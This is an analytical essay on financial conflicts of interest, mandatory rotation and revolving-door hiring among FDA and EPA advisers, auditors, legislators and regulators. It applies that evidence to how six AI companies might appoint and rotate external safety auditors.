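*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) found that advisers who owned shares only in the sponsor, or were paid to speak only for it, were more likely to vote in its favour. Advisers who received fees for talks and similar work from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than advisers with no ties. Two earlier studies, one commissioned by the FDA, had found no significant link between ties and votes, but they had much less data.

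Like a commercial evaluator with many clients, an adviser with ties to several companies has less to lose by offending one of them. But the same results would appear if companies invited people who already believed in their drugs onto their advisory boards. Pham-Kanter's study shows that an exclusive tie predicts a vote, but not whether the money changed anyone's mind. Distinguishing between one client and several is still useful in a conflict-of-interest rule, though the independence clause for the EU's scientific panel does not do so.

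Later research gives more reason to be cautious about the size of the bias. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* found a weak link between ties and votes for approval when it used the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts. Under a broader measure, advisers with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Differences in expertise explained votes better than either measure did. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) tried to estimate each adviser's skill separately from bias, because the people companies want to hire may also be the best judges of a drug. If so, banning every tie would remove skill along with bias.

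### Would different members have reached different conclusions?

Lurie and colleagues recounted the votes without the advisers who had conflicts. The result became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and stayed the same at four. No majority for the drug became a majority against it, or the reverse. Part of the shift at the 31 meetings would have occurred whatever the advisers' reasons for voting yes, because most committees supported the drug, and removing anyone from a committee that voted twelve to nothing shrinks the margin.

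In 2005, outside the period of the study, a committee considered whether three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors should stay on the market despite their risks. Advisers who had received consulting fees from one or more of the manufacturers cast 93 percent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 percent among the others. Without their votes, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. Conflicts seem to make no difference to most recommendations, but they can matter when a vote is close, and nobody knows beforehand which votes will be close.

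A committee can usually manage without one member, but excluding people for conflicts of interest can remove the expertise it most needs. When a committee discussed whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart, no cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

Replacements are probably much harder to find in some fields than in others. Advisers declared conflicts in 51 percent of their appearances on the anaesthetic drugs committee but in 10 percent on the reproductive health committee. Seven of the 16 committees had rates of 20 percent or less, which Lurie and colleagues took as a sign that the FDA could find advisers largely free of conflicts if it tried hard enough. That is plausible for reproductive health, but a rule excluding advisers with conflicts might have removed half the anaesthetics committee.

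Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007, then relaxed the rules in 2012 after complaints that the limits made seats hard to fill. The vacancy rate would be a poor measure of the harm from these limits, because an empty seat counts the same whether or not another committee member has the missing expertise. It would also miss cases where the FDA fills a seat with someone less qualified.

Members of the public who spoke at the meetings Lurie and colleagues studied were more likely than committee members to have a financial conflict. At least 37 percent of the 771 public speakers had one, compared with 29 percent of committee members. Nearly nine in ten of the speakers' conflicts were with the sponsor. Sponsors had flown speakers in on 47 occasions, and in at least 32 cases a patient group had received money from a company that the decision could affect. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded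 organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined how many of the patient and consumer representatives on the committees are active in groups that industry funds. The FDA has paid less attention to this kind of tie than to scientists' own ties.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the FDA followed most of its advisory committees' recommendations between 2010 and 2021, but consulted fewer committees over time. When they disagreed, the FDA was more often the one favouring approval. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that employees of regulated companies would no longer serve on the committees unless the law required it. Drug companies' representatives already had no vote, so removing them could affect the discussion but not the vote count.

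### The EPA bars its own grant holders

The EPA had 22 advisory committees in 2017. The Science Advisory Board reviews the science behind a wide range of the agency's rules. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee has only seven members but is influential, because the EPA must explain any important departure from its advice when proposing an air quality standard. Replacing members can therefore make a policy change much easier to defend.

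In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, President Trump's appointee as head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), issued a directive on committee membership. EPA's *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017) sets out four aims: independence from the agency, more members from state, tribal and local governments, a wider geographic spread, and "fresh perspectives" through regular rotation. To ensure independence, Pruitt barred anyone who currently held an EPA research grant from serving.

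The ban addressed a reasonable worry that scientists who depend on an agency for research money might hesitate to criticise it. The EPA calculated that members of three committees had received more than $77 million in EPA grants over three years while advising the agency, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act mentions influence by the appointing authority. But the committees have no say in who gets grants. Existing ethics rules also kept members from advising on matters specific to their own grant or university, while letting them advise on general questions, such as how much soot in the air is harmful.

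Pruitt's directive excluded EPA grant holders but exempted state, tribal and local agencies that received grants, and it did not bar people paid by regulated industries. At a House hearing in 2019, a witness named Burke argued that the EPA should exclude people paid by industry just as it excluded grant holders, according to Courthouse News. The FDA evidence supports the comparison because it concerns the same kind of tie to regulated companies.

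The ban forced academics to choose between their research and their committee seats. Elizabeth Anne Sheppard, a biostatistician at the University of Washington, gave up her role in a $3 million grant for research on the health effects of air pollution so that she could stay on the clean air committee. Others could not do the same. The EPA had already judged grant holders good enough to win competitive funding, so the ban was likely to exclude some of the most knowledgeable candidates.

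### Who left and who arrived

Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, compared the committees' membership at the start of Trump's presidency with their membership about 15 months later. Their report, *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019), uses the same period after Barack Obama took office in 2009 as a benchmark. The Board of Scientific Counselors, listed in the table, advises the EPA on its research.

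| | January 2009 to March 2010 | January 2017 to March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Academics on the Science Advisory Board | 83% to 82% | 77% to 50% |
| Academics on the Board of Scientific Counselors | 55% to 56% | 65% to 20% |
| Science Advisory Board members from the South | 30% to 33% | 28% to 52% |
| Science Advisory Board members who left | 35% | 45% |
| Board of Scientific Counselors members who left | 18% | 71% |

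Only slightly more people left the Science Advisory Board than after the previous change of president, but the EPA chose different kinds of people to replace them. Because the board routinely loses a third of its members after an election, a new administration can change the board's character substantially without dismissing anybody.

The EPA defended the result, telling GAO that a board with 77 percent academics had been unbalanced and that it had reduced their share on purpose. It added that five of the twelve people who left the Board of Scientific Counselors had already served six years and could not continue. An EPA spokesman said that state, local and tribal experts had never had a larger part in its scientific committees, according to The Hill's *Watchdog finds EPA skirted rules when appointing industry leaders to science boards*.

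The geographic aim is harder to believe, because over half of the Science Advisory Board now came from one of the country's four census regions, while the north-east's share fell from 28 to 14 percent. The rotation aim was also weak, because the EPA's announcement called for rotating members "regularly" but set no maximum number of years. That let the administrator decide when each member should leave, whereas the six-year limit on the Board of Scientific Counselors applied to an administrator's allies and critics alike.

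GAO also examined how the EPA chose 20 people for the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee in the 2018 fiscal year. Under the agency's handbook, staff were supposed to write down which candidates they considered best qualified and why, but no such record existed for these appointments. Senior officials instead asked for briefings and then chose from the full list of nominees. The EPA called this more rigorous, but it did not give GAO the briefing documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether its staff recommended the people it appointed.

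Some of the EPA's failings were ordinary neglect. On 17 of 74 financial disclosure forms, no ethics official had signed to confirm that the member had followed the rules, and the government's ethics office had found similar gaps in forms from 2015. GAO found no notable change in membership on 14 of the 18 committees it could compare. The changes were mainly on committees that review science or advise on clean air and pesticides.

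In October 2018 the EPA went further and disbanded a panel of specialists helping the clean air committee review the standards for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot that people inhale. It also dropped plans for a similar panel on ozone. The law reserves three of the committee's seven seats for a member of the National Academy of Sciences, a physician and a state air pollution official. Seven people can hardly cover everything from toxicology to statistics in depth. In December 2020 the EPA decided to leave the particulate standards unchanged.

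### What the courts could and could not undo

Scientists and campaign groups challenged the ban on grant holders in three lawsuits. In two of them, district courts ruled that they had no power to review the ban, but appeals courts overturned both rulings in 2020, according to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *DC Circuit Weighs in on EPA’s Science Mandates*. In the third, a New York court ruled against the EPA and then struck down the ban in April 2020.

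Tatel, writing for the appeals court in Washington, objected mainly that Pruitt's directive reversed the EPA's earlier policy without mentioning it. The agency's handbook had advised that winning a competitive grant should generally raise no doubt about a scientist's ability to give independent advice on other projects. The directive also ignored the possibility that the ban would exclude the best-qualified people, and the EPA had not sought the ethics office's agreement. The ruling did not make it illegal to exclude grant holders, so a later administrator could try again with a proper explanation and the right procedure.

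The victory also came too late to change much. The ban had been in force for almost two and a half years, and National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out* notes that the New York court did not require the EPA to reopen any committee. People the EPA had appointed under the unlawful ban could therefore keep their seats.

### Clearing the boards again

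The next administration removed them. In March 2021, two months after Joe Biden became president, the EPA announced it would choose new members for the Science Advisory Board and the clean air committee. It said it was correcting the previous administration's decisions, including those that led to the loss of the air pollution panels. A week before it named the new members in June, it announced it would reconsider the particulate standards. The new clean air committee later voted for stricter ones.

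Two former members with industry experience, Stanley Young and Louis Anthony Cox, sued. They complained that nobody on the clean air committee represented industry and that five of its seven members held EPA grants, although the EPA disputed some of these. Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against them in *Young v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). He held that a scientific committee did not need an industry member and that experts in fields such as toxicology, respiratory medicine and biostatistics gave this one enough balance. He accepted that they might be right that all the new members favoured stricter standards, but held that this did not make the committee unlawful.

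Biden's EPA used a fairer procedure than Pruitt's. It considered all 115 nominees, encouraged former members to reapply and chose two people who had served under Trump. Sheppard, who had given up her grant, was also among the seven chosen. But the administration wanted to revisit a standard, and it first replaced everyone who would advise on it. The new members may have agreed with one another because the evidence on particulate matter was strong, or because officials had selected people who already agreed. The law required the EPA to show only which disciplines the members came from, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

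In January 2025, within two weeks of Trump's return to office, the EPA again dismissed the members of both boards. By then each party had shown that it could dismiss them, so a scientist considering a seat had to expect to lose it at the next change of president.

The EPA's Children's Health Protection Advisory Committee (CHPAC) lapsed more quietly. Its members' terms ended in February 2026, and the EPA appointed nobody, though it had said it would fill the seats by 1 March. Borst (2026), in *EPA’s children’s health advisory committee languishes*, reported in July that the committee had been defunct for months. On 30 September, former CHPAC members (2026) wrote to the EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, that the committee had not met for over a year. The administration had not announced that it no longer wanted the committee's advice, and its own children's health strategy had assigned the committee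 work.

Whether the cause was policy or neglect, officials did not have to dismiss anyone or defend a new rule in court. Staggered terms would have left some members in place in March. A rule that members stay until their successors arrive would have done the same, but an administration could then keep members it liked for years by appointing nobody else.

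## Company auditors and state legislators under compulsory rotation

Company audits and US state legislatures provide better evidence about the effect of turnover than the EPA's replacement of its scientific advisers, because the law fixes when auditors and legislators must leave, however good their work has been. At the EPA, the officials who removed the old advisers also chose the new ones, so it is hard to separate the effect of turnover from the effect of that choice.

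An auditor checks whether a company's published accounts are accurate. The company pays for the audit and often prefers to keep an auditor it gets on with. Supporters of compulsory rotation argue that a new auditor has no friendships with the managers and no past approvals to defend. Opponents reply that a new auditor doesn't know the business and will miss things. The same argument now matters for AI, because six US companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

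### Changing the partner or the firm

A senior accountant called the lead partner runs a large audit, and a review partner checks the lead partner's work. Under partner rotation, both hand over to colleagues, while their firm keeps the client, the files and usually much of the team. Under firm rotation, a competing firm takes over the audit.

| | Longest time for a lead partner | Longest time for an audit firm |
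|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 years, then 5 years away | No limit |
| European Union | 7 years, then 3 years away | 10 years, or up to 20 with a new tender and 24 with joint auditors |
| Italy | 7 years | 9 years |

The US audit profession began requiring partners to rotate in the 1970s. After Enron collapsed in 2001, followed by its auditor Arthur Andersen, a partner's maximum term fell from seven years to five and the required time away rose from two years to five. The EU added firm rotation for listed companies, banks and insurers in 2014, and *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (FM magazine, 2014) describes the extensions it allows. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), consulted on firm rotation in 2011 but did not adopt it. Its consultation paper quoted the view that Andersen would have had a very different relationship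 with Enron in 1996 if it had known that a rival would take over in 1997.

### Five years with the same partner

*On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), the largest American study, used confidential PCAOB records of who led each audit and how many hours they worked. It followed 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. These clients made up 85 percent of the US stock market by value. The data include 3,852 changes of lead partner, 62 percent of them forced by the five-year limit.

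The study compared each client with itself at different points in a partner's term, which controls for lasting differences between companies. No one can observe audit quality directly, so the study used several signs of a poor audit, including accounts the company later had to correct, failed inspections, and unusually large accruals. Accruals are accounting entries that record income or costs before cash changes hands, and managers can use them to make profits look better.

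On nearly all these measures, quality neither rose nor fell over the five years. The exception was that companies announced more corrections of old accounts soon after a new partner arrived. Companies announced corrections in about 6 percent of all years, and the estimated rate was about two percentage points higher in a partner's first year than in the fifth. This effect is larger than the study's summary, "little support for fresh-look benefits", suggests. New partners seem to have found some mistakes that their predecessors had missed or accepted, but errors were just as likely to enter the accounts under a new partner as under a longer-serving one.

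Rotation modestly lowered fees and added work. In the first year of a partner's term, fees were about 1.4 percent lower than in the third year, and the audit took about 2 percent more hours. By the fifth year, the lead partner was working about 15 percent fewer hours on the client than in the third. This may be partly efficiency and partly "shadowing", in which the next partner starts learning the job before the current one leaves. At large clients, total partner hours rose in the final year, and the incoming lead partner then needed no extra hours in the first year. At small clients, which showed no sign of shadowing, the new partner worked about 5 percent more hours in the first year.

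In a smaller study, four researchers checked the result with public data. They searched 1.3 million company filings and found 171 partner changes that companies attributed to the five-year limit. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020), they found no improvement in the two years after a change and some evidence of more serious misstatements, though these were too rare for a firm conclusion.

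Both sides of the rotation debate can cite these findings. Quality may hold up for five years because long service does no harm, or because the limit removes partners before harm sets in. No partner in the data stayed longer, so Gipper and colleagues could not tell whether a ten-year limit would work as well. American auditors also face lawsuits, investors who scrutinise the accounts, and PCAOB inspectors, who found deficiencies in 34 percent of the sampled audits they inspected. A rule that seems harmless under these conditions might work differently where auditors face no such scrutiny.

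### Nine years with the same firm

Changing the whole firm is more disruptive than changing only the partner. In the American data, fees were about 15 percent lower and hours about 9 percent higher in the first year under a new firm than in the first year under a new partner from the same firm. Inspectors were also about 14 percentage points more likely to find a deficiency. The estimates imply that this last gap closes by about the fourth year. But these companies chose to change firms, perhaps sometimes because of a dispute over their accounts, and that could explain some of the difference.

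Italy's experience largely avoids this problem because the law forces companies to change auditors. Italy introduced mandatory audit firm rotation in 1975 and applied it to all listed companies from the mid-1980s. For the next two decades, a company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice. In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta used this arrangement to examine whether auditors become stricter once their appointment can no longer be renewed. They studied 1,184 sets of annual accounts from 171 companies between 1985 and 2004.

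The main measure was working capital, roughly what customers owe a company plus its stock of goods, minus what it owes its suppliers. If this rises faster than sales, the company may be overstating its profits. The unexplained part of working capital was 1.2 percent of sales lower in an auditor's last three years than in the first three. Companies also recognised losses sooner, and investors responded to reported profits as if they trusted them more.

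This supports the idea that a final, non-renewable term makes an auditor more independent. But an auditor in year eight also knows the client better than one in year two, and the study cannot fully separate independence from experience. In a simple comparison of averages, accounts in the second term were no more cautious than those in the first, which fits the loss of renewal better than it fits steady learning. Cautious accounts are also not necessarily accurate. Because every company in the sample had to rotate auditors, the study shows how auditors behave under the rule but not whether the rule made Italy better off.

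The other Italian evidence on that question is unfavourable. *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio, 2015) found that a new firm worked 17 percent more hours in its first year but charged 16 percent less. Its higher fees in later years more than made up for the discount. The outgoing firm charged 7 percent more than normal in its final year, with no sign that it reduced its effort. The quality of the accounts was lower in the first three years after a change than later. Disciplinary records also suggest that the early years are worse. Of the suspensions that Italy's market regulator imposed on audit partners between 1992 and 2004, 58 percent concerned the first three years with a client. Only 39 percent of the accounts in the 171-company study came from the first three years, although the two samples differ.

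Italy's two limits can also combine badly. A partner may lead a client's audit for seven years and a firm may keep the client for nine, so if the first partner serves the full seven, the second has only two. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality where the partner had the shorter of the two periods. They had predicted this because such a partner has less reason to learn about the client. Being near the end of a term seems to help an auditor who has already spent six years with a client, but not one who has just arrived.

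### What Europe's wider experiment has added

Evidence from the EU's 2014 law is more favorable to firm rotation. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, examined "key audit matters", the part of an audit report that describes what needed most attention. New firms brought more of a fresh look than new partners did, probably because a new partner inherits the firm's standard methods. But describing different problems doesn't necessarily mean the audit was better.

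EUTRUST's *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver?* summarises a study by Mnif and Bouassida (2026) that found fewer signs of manipulated profits among European listed companies after the reform. The reform also restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their clients and strengthened the board committees that oversee audits, so the improvement can't be attributed to rotation alone. The same study associated longer relationships between auditors and clients, which the reform was meant to end, with less manipulation.

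Such associations can mislead, however, because companies and auditors who work well together may stay together longer. Zhou, Weber and Wen (2024), in *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research*, criticise earlier studies for comparing different audit relationships instead of examining how quality changes within one. The PCAOB study and the study of Italy's last three-year term avoid this mistake, which is a good reason to give them more weight.

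The EU also hoped that rotation would make a few large firms less dominant in the audit market by giving smaller ones more chances to bid. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* compared the companies covered by the rule with unlisted European companies, the United States and Italy, and estimated that concentration fell little or not at all. Frequent tenders favour firms that can afford to prepare for them, so rotation may move work among the existing auditors without bringing in new ones.

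### Legislators who cannot run again

Term limits go further than partner rotation, because a legislator has to leave the body altogether. Between 1990 and 2000, 21 US states adopted limits for their legislators, and courts or legislatures later removed them in six. The limits took effect in different years, so researchers can compare legislatures that had them with those that did not.

In *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, Fouirnaies and Hall (2022) studied how legislators' activity changes in the last term the law allows. They measured the change for each legislator and compared it with the change among colleagues who could still run. Simply comparing legislators who reach the limit with those who lose early would mislead, because the first group may be more capable or hard-working. The study covered about 780,000 bills, 16 million votes and 6,000 legislators.

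Fouirnaies and Hall found that state legislators sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes in their last term, and that the drop was largest among those who never ran for any office again. It is unclear whether the public lost much, since a legislator may sponsor a bill mainly to impress voters. In a summary of their work, Fouirnaies and Hall concede that they do not know whether the extra effort before an election improves government.

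Italian auditors became stricter in their last term, whereas American legislators did less. This is most likely because an auditor knew that a competitor would soon go through the accounts and might expose any negligence. A retiring legislator has no successor checking old committee work, and voters can no longer punish absences. Legislators who sought another office still had someone to impress. A final term therefore seems to improve work only when somebody will examine it later.

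*The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) reports the main survey evidence, collected from legislators in all 50 states in 2002. Term limits had virtually no effect on the demographic background or ideology of those who won office, which will disappoint anyone who expects forced turnover to open a body to new groups. The limits created vacancies, but the same parties, donors and voters chose who filled them. Legislators in states with term limits did report paying less attention to their own districts and more to other concerns, which supporters of the limits might welcome.

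### Whether power moves to those who stay

Critics of term limits predict that inexperienced legislators will depend on governors' officials, legislative staff and lobbyists, who stay when legislators leave. Under a six-year limit, even if every member serves the full six years and departures are evenly spread, the average member has served only three. A committee chair in their fifth year at the capitol may have to question an agency's budget with officials who have prepared twenty.

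The prediction holds up well for the executive. Carey and colleagues found that governors and state agencies gained influence over legislation, while majority-party leaders and committee chairs lost it. This finding relies on legislators' own impressions, but Kousser (2005) used budget negotiations and other records in *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism* and reached a similar conclusion: legislatures with term limits were weaker in bargaining with governors.

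The evidence on lobbyists and staff is less clear. New members need information that lobbyists can supply, but lobbyists also lose friendships they spent years building when members leave. Legislative staff may gain from members' inexperience, but they can lose their jobs when the member they work for leaves. Staying longer is evidently not enough to gain power. Governors and agencies also had formal authority and information that legislators could not easily get elsewhere.

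AI developers similarly know more than their evaluators, and the gap grows each time an experienced evaluator has to leave. The developer's staff still know where earlier tests went wrong, but the new evaluator has to ask them. Good records and a period of overlap with the outgoing evaluator would help.

Voters in California in 2012 and Michigan in 2022 decided that their original term limits were too tight. They replaced rules that allowed six years in the lower house with a limit of twelve years in total, which a member can spend entirely in one chamber. This gave members longer to use what they had learned.

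### Outside auditors for six AI companies

The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies, signed in September 2026, will soon raise these questions in practice. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that the administration's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing the date. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors will therefore arrive before the companies have settled some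 of the standards the auditors might check them against.

The United States does not license AI safety auditors, so nobody can say exactly how many organisations are qualified. The 19 organisations whose experts discussed the EU's criteria for external evaluators in July provide a rough guide. Taking part did not certify them, and some may be too small for a continuing audit or too close to one of the six companies. Apollo Research and METR have relevant experience, but they have worked with developers, and people from both sit on the EU's scientific panel. Large accounting firms could supply more staff, but they would have to hire people who understand frontier models and might have to stop selling other services to the companies they audit.

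Even a small pool of auditors could support rotation if it included a spare. Suppose there were six companies and six acceptable auditors, and confidentiality limited each auditor to one company at a time. No company could change auditor on its own, because every alternative would be busy. All six could swap at once, but then every audit would be in its weak early period at the same time. With a seventh auditor, one company could change each year, and each auditor would stay for six years. The hard part would be finding a seventh that all six companies could use, since an evaluator that is independent of Google may depend on OpenAI.

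The audit evidence favours rotating individuals first. An evaluation organisation could replace its lead evaluator every three to five years, have the successor shadow the last months of work, and change the reviewer at a different time. This needs no second organisation, although a very small organisation may have only one person who can lead. Rotating individuals does not reduce the organisation's own dependence on the client. A single fixed contract of about six years would address that better than a series of annual ones, because the organisation would not have to please the client to win a renewal. Changing organisations every year or two would be a mistake because, if the Italian pattern holds, nearly all the work would fall in the period when auditors perform worst.

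Six years may be a reasonable limit even though models change every few months. Much of an auditor's knowledge of last year's model will be out of date, but an auditor also learns who can delay a release, which logs are complete and which managers give straight answers, and that knowledge lasts longer. The six years should include earlier work for the same company. With less than four weeks to hire, companies will probably choose evaluators they already know, and a limit counted only from January 2027 would leave out the relationships it was meant to restrict.

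A maximum term also does nothing to stop a company from dropping its auditor early. In the American data, 38 percent of partner changes came before the five-year limit. The unexplained ones tended to follow bad inspection results, which suggests that audit firms were often removing partners whose work was poor. But before Enron collapsed, Andersen took partner Carl Bass off the Enron account, an example Gipper and colleagues give when discussing partners who lose a client after challenging its accounting. An AI company could likewise replace a critical evaluator and call it rotation. PCAOB inspectors can check whether a dismissed accountant's work was good. AI companies' auditors will need a similar inspector, with access to their working papers, before outsiders can tell whether an auditor was dismissed for poor work or for the company's convenience.

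## Patent examiners, financial regulators and the pull of industry jobs

A tester whose two-year appointment at a safety institute ends needs a new employer, unlike an accountant who rotates off an audit and stays with the same firm. The most likely employers are the companies that build the models the tester has been judging. Nobody has measured whether the prospect of such a job changes the results of AI tests. Economists have looked for this effect among patent examiners, securities lawyers and bank regulators, and they disagree even about its direction.

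### Leniency or skill

Suppose an official could earn $100,000 more a year at a company. If approving the company's application raised the chance of a job offer by two percentage points, the approval would be worth $2,000 to the official in expected extra first-year pay. But if the company likes to hire people who catch mistakes, a well-argued refusal might raise the chance by just as much, giving the official an equal incentive to be strict. A bigger pay gap strengthens the incentive, but whether it favors leniency or strictness depends on what the company looks for in the people it hires.

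On the leniency account, which researchers call "rent-seeking" or "quid pro quo", employers want lenient treatment now or friends inside the agency later. If this is right, officials who plan to leave will be more lenient toward the firm that eventually hires them than toward other firms. They will also be more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them, especially when jobs are plentiful. Officials who never leave will not show this pattern.

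The skill account assumes that employers pay for expertise. That would give officials a reason to work hard and win difficult cases, so those who later leave should be at least as tough as those who stay, and toughest if they join an employer that needs their particular expertise. In a variant called "regulatory schooling", officials favour complicated rules because knowing those rules makes them valuable. The public would then suffer from needless complexity rather than lax enforcement.

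Both accounts can be true of the same person, who may be strict with most firms and lenient with one. Able people may also be both stricter and more likely to leave, whatever their incentives.

### A million patent applications

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann linked just over a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms that some of those examiners later joined. The office assigns applications within each specialist unit roughly at random, so examiners could not favour a firm just by picking its easy cases.

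Examiners were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant a patent if the firm that filed the application later hired them. The usual grant rate was about two-thirds. The 8.5-point estimate comes from the strictest comparison, which accounts for how generous each examiner generally was and how well each firm did with other examiners.

Tabakovic and Wollmann give good evidence that the prospect of a job, and not just admiration for a firm's work, led patent examiners to favour their future employers. Examiners tended to find jobs near their old universities, and those who left the patent office had been more generous to firms in those areas, while those who stayed had not. They had all chosen their universities before seeing any applications, so admiration for a firm's work can't easily explain the difference. Leavers were also about five points more generous to other firms in the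 same ZIP code as their future employer, and they favoured the future employer most in years when firms were hiring.

Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations in later patents, which suggests that the examiners were approving weaker inventions for these firms. An unspoken understanding would produce the same figures as an explicit deal. The damage to the office as a whole was limited, because examiners who later became patent practitioners decided only 7 percent of the applications, and their future employers had filed only some of those.

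### Lawyers who sued and then changed sides

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, loses many of its trial lawyers to firms that defend companies against it. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about false financial reporting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent left for private law firms. The study measured how tough enforcement was by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

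SEC lawyers who left for private firms had won larger damages in cases that had damages, but were otherwise much like their colleagues. The toughest were those who joined firms that specialised in fighting the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined firms in the middle of the range of specialisation, those who joined firms in the top quarter had won 28 percent higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to involve charges against the chief executive. These results fit the skill account well. However, a few measures showed some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

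The study covers only cases the SEC filed, so it cannot detect a lawyer who persuaded colleagues not to file one. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that current and former SEC staff had been in contact long before investigations reached that stage. deHaan and colleagues tried an indirect check, reasoning that lawyers have less freedom to drop a heavily publicized case, so a lenient lawyer would have to show leniency later, in choosing the charges. They found no sign of this, but this is weak reassurance about cases that received no publicity.

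A smaller part of the study covers moves in the opposite direction, from industry into government. It found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private firms and those who had not. This is mildly encouraging for agencies that recruit from industry, although law firms are one step removed from the companies the SEC sues.

### Bank regulators and the firms that hire them

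*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for US bank regulators. Slightly more regulators moved to the private sector in periods of strict enforcement, whereas fewer should have moved if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Many more people also joined the regulators in those periods, perhaps to learn rules that had become valuable to know.

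Lucca and colleagues admit that this test is somewhat naive. It uses the number of severe orders an agency issued in a given state and year, and does not measure how any one official treated any one bank. A bank in trouble with its regulator needs someone who knows the regulator, and may hire a lenient official as readily as a strict one.

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examined financial firms' hiring of former regulators. Of the 994 listed firms in its sample, 31 percent had at least one former regulator on the board or among senior executives, according to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*. When a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to the industry. Investors might have expected either favours or better management, and the rise alone does not show which.

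The changes after the hire favour the skill account. In the following quarter, firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5 percent of its average, and the firm borrowed less. Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years on either side of the hire. However, they counted only public actions, and bank examiners' ratings are confidential, so a generous rating would not appear in their data.

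### Why the findings differ

| Officials | Next employer | What outsiders can see | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent examiners | Law firms that file applications | The patent, but rarely a reason to question it | Leniency towards future employers |
| SEC trial lawyers | Law firms that defend companies | Cases filed, but not cases dropped | Mostly greater toughness |
| Bank regulators | Private employers, including banks | Formal orders, but not ratings | More departures when enforcement is strict |
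| Former regulators in senior posts | Financial firms | Public penalties | Lower risk after the hire, little sign of favours |

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann compare how the same examiner treats different firms, which is the right way to look for favouritism. The SEC study mainly compares lawyers with one another, so it could miss a lawyer who was tough on average but spared one firm's clients.

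The employers also want different things. A firm that files patents wants them granted. Companies hire a firm to defend them against the SEC because they fear the agency, so the firm can attract clients by hiring a lawyer who won large damages for the SEC.

Discretion probably matters most. A supervisor has to approve a junior examiner's decisions, but supervisors are busy and have reason to keep output high, so approval is mostly a formality. The applicant will not complain about a generous decision, and the firm knows which examiner to credit because the examiner's name is on the cover sheet of each letter. By contrast, an SEC lawyer's work is visible in court. Results can differ even within one agency. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) cites research suggesting that moves by the heads of SEC divisions, who have wider discretion than trial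 lawyers, may expose the agency to cultural bias.

### What a waiting period does

US law imposes a one-year cooling-off period on federal officials whose basic pay reaches a set threshold. During that year they may take a job in industry, but they may not contact their old agency on official matters or advise foreign entities. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses the payroll records of 22 million federal employees to study how people responded to the rule.

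In 35 agencies, unusually many people earned just less than the rule's pay threshold. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 31 percent of regulators in such agencies held their pay down, giving up about $11,000 each. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the threshold only after that, so a quirk of the pay scale is an unlikely explanation. Officials probably wouldn't give up that much money unless the rule affected their job prospects.

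These were also some of the better officials, who had won more promotions and bigger bonuses than their colleagues but accepted fewer promotions as they approached the threshold. This gives some support to the objection that cooling-off periods drive away the most skilled people, although these officials avoided senior posts rather than leaving government. A rule based on duties would be harder to avoid than one based on pay.

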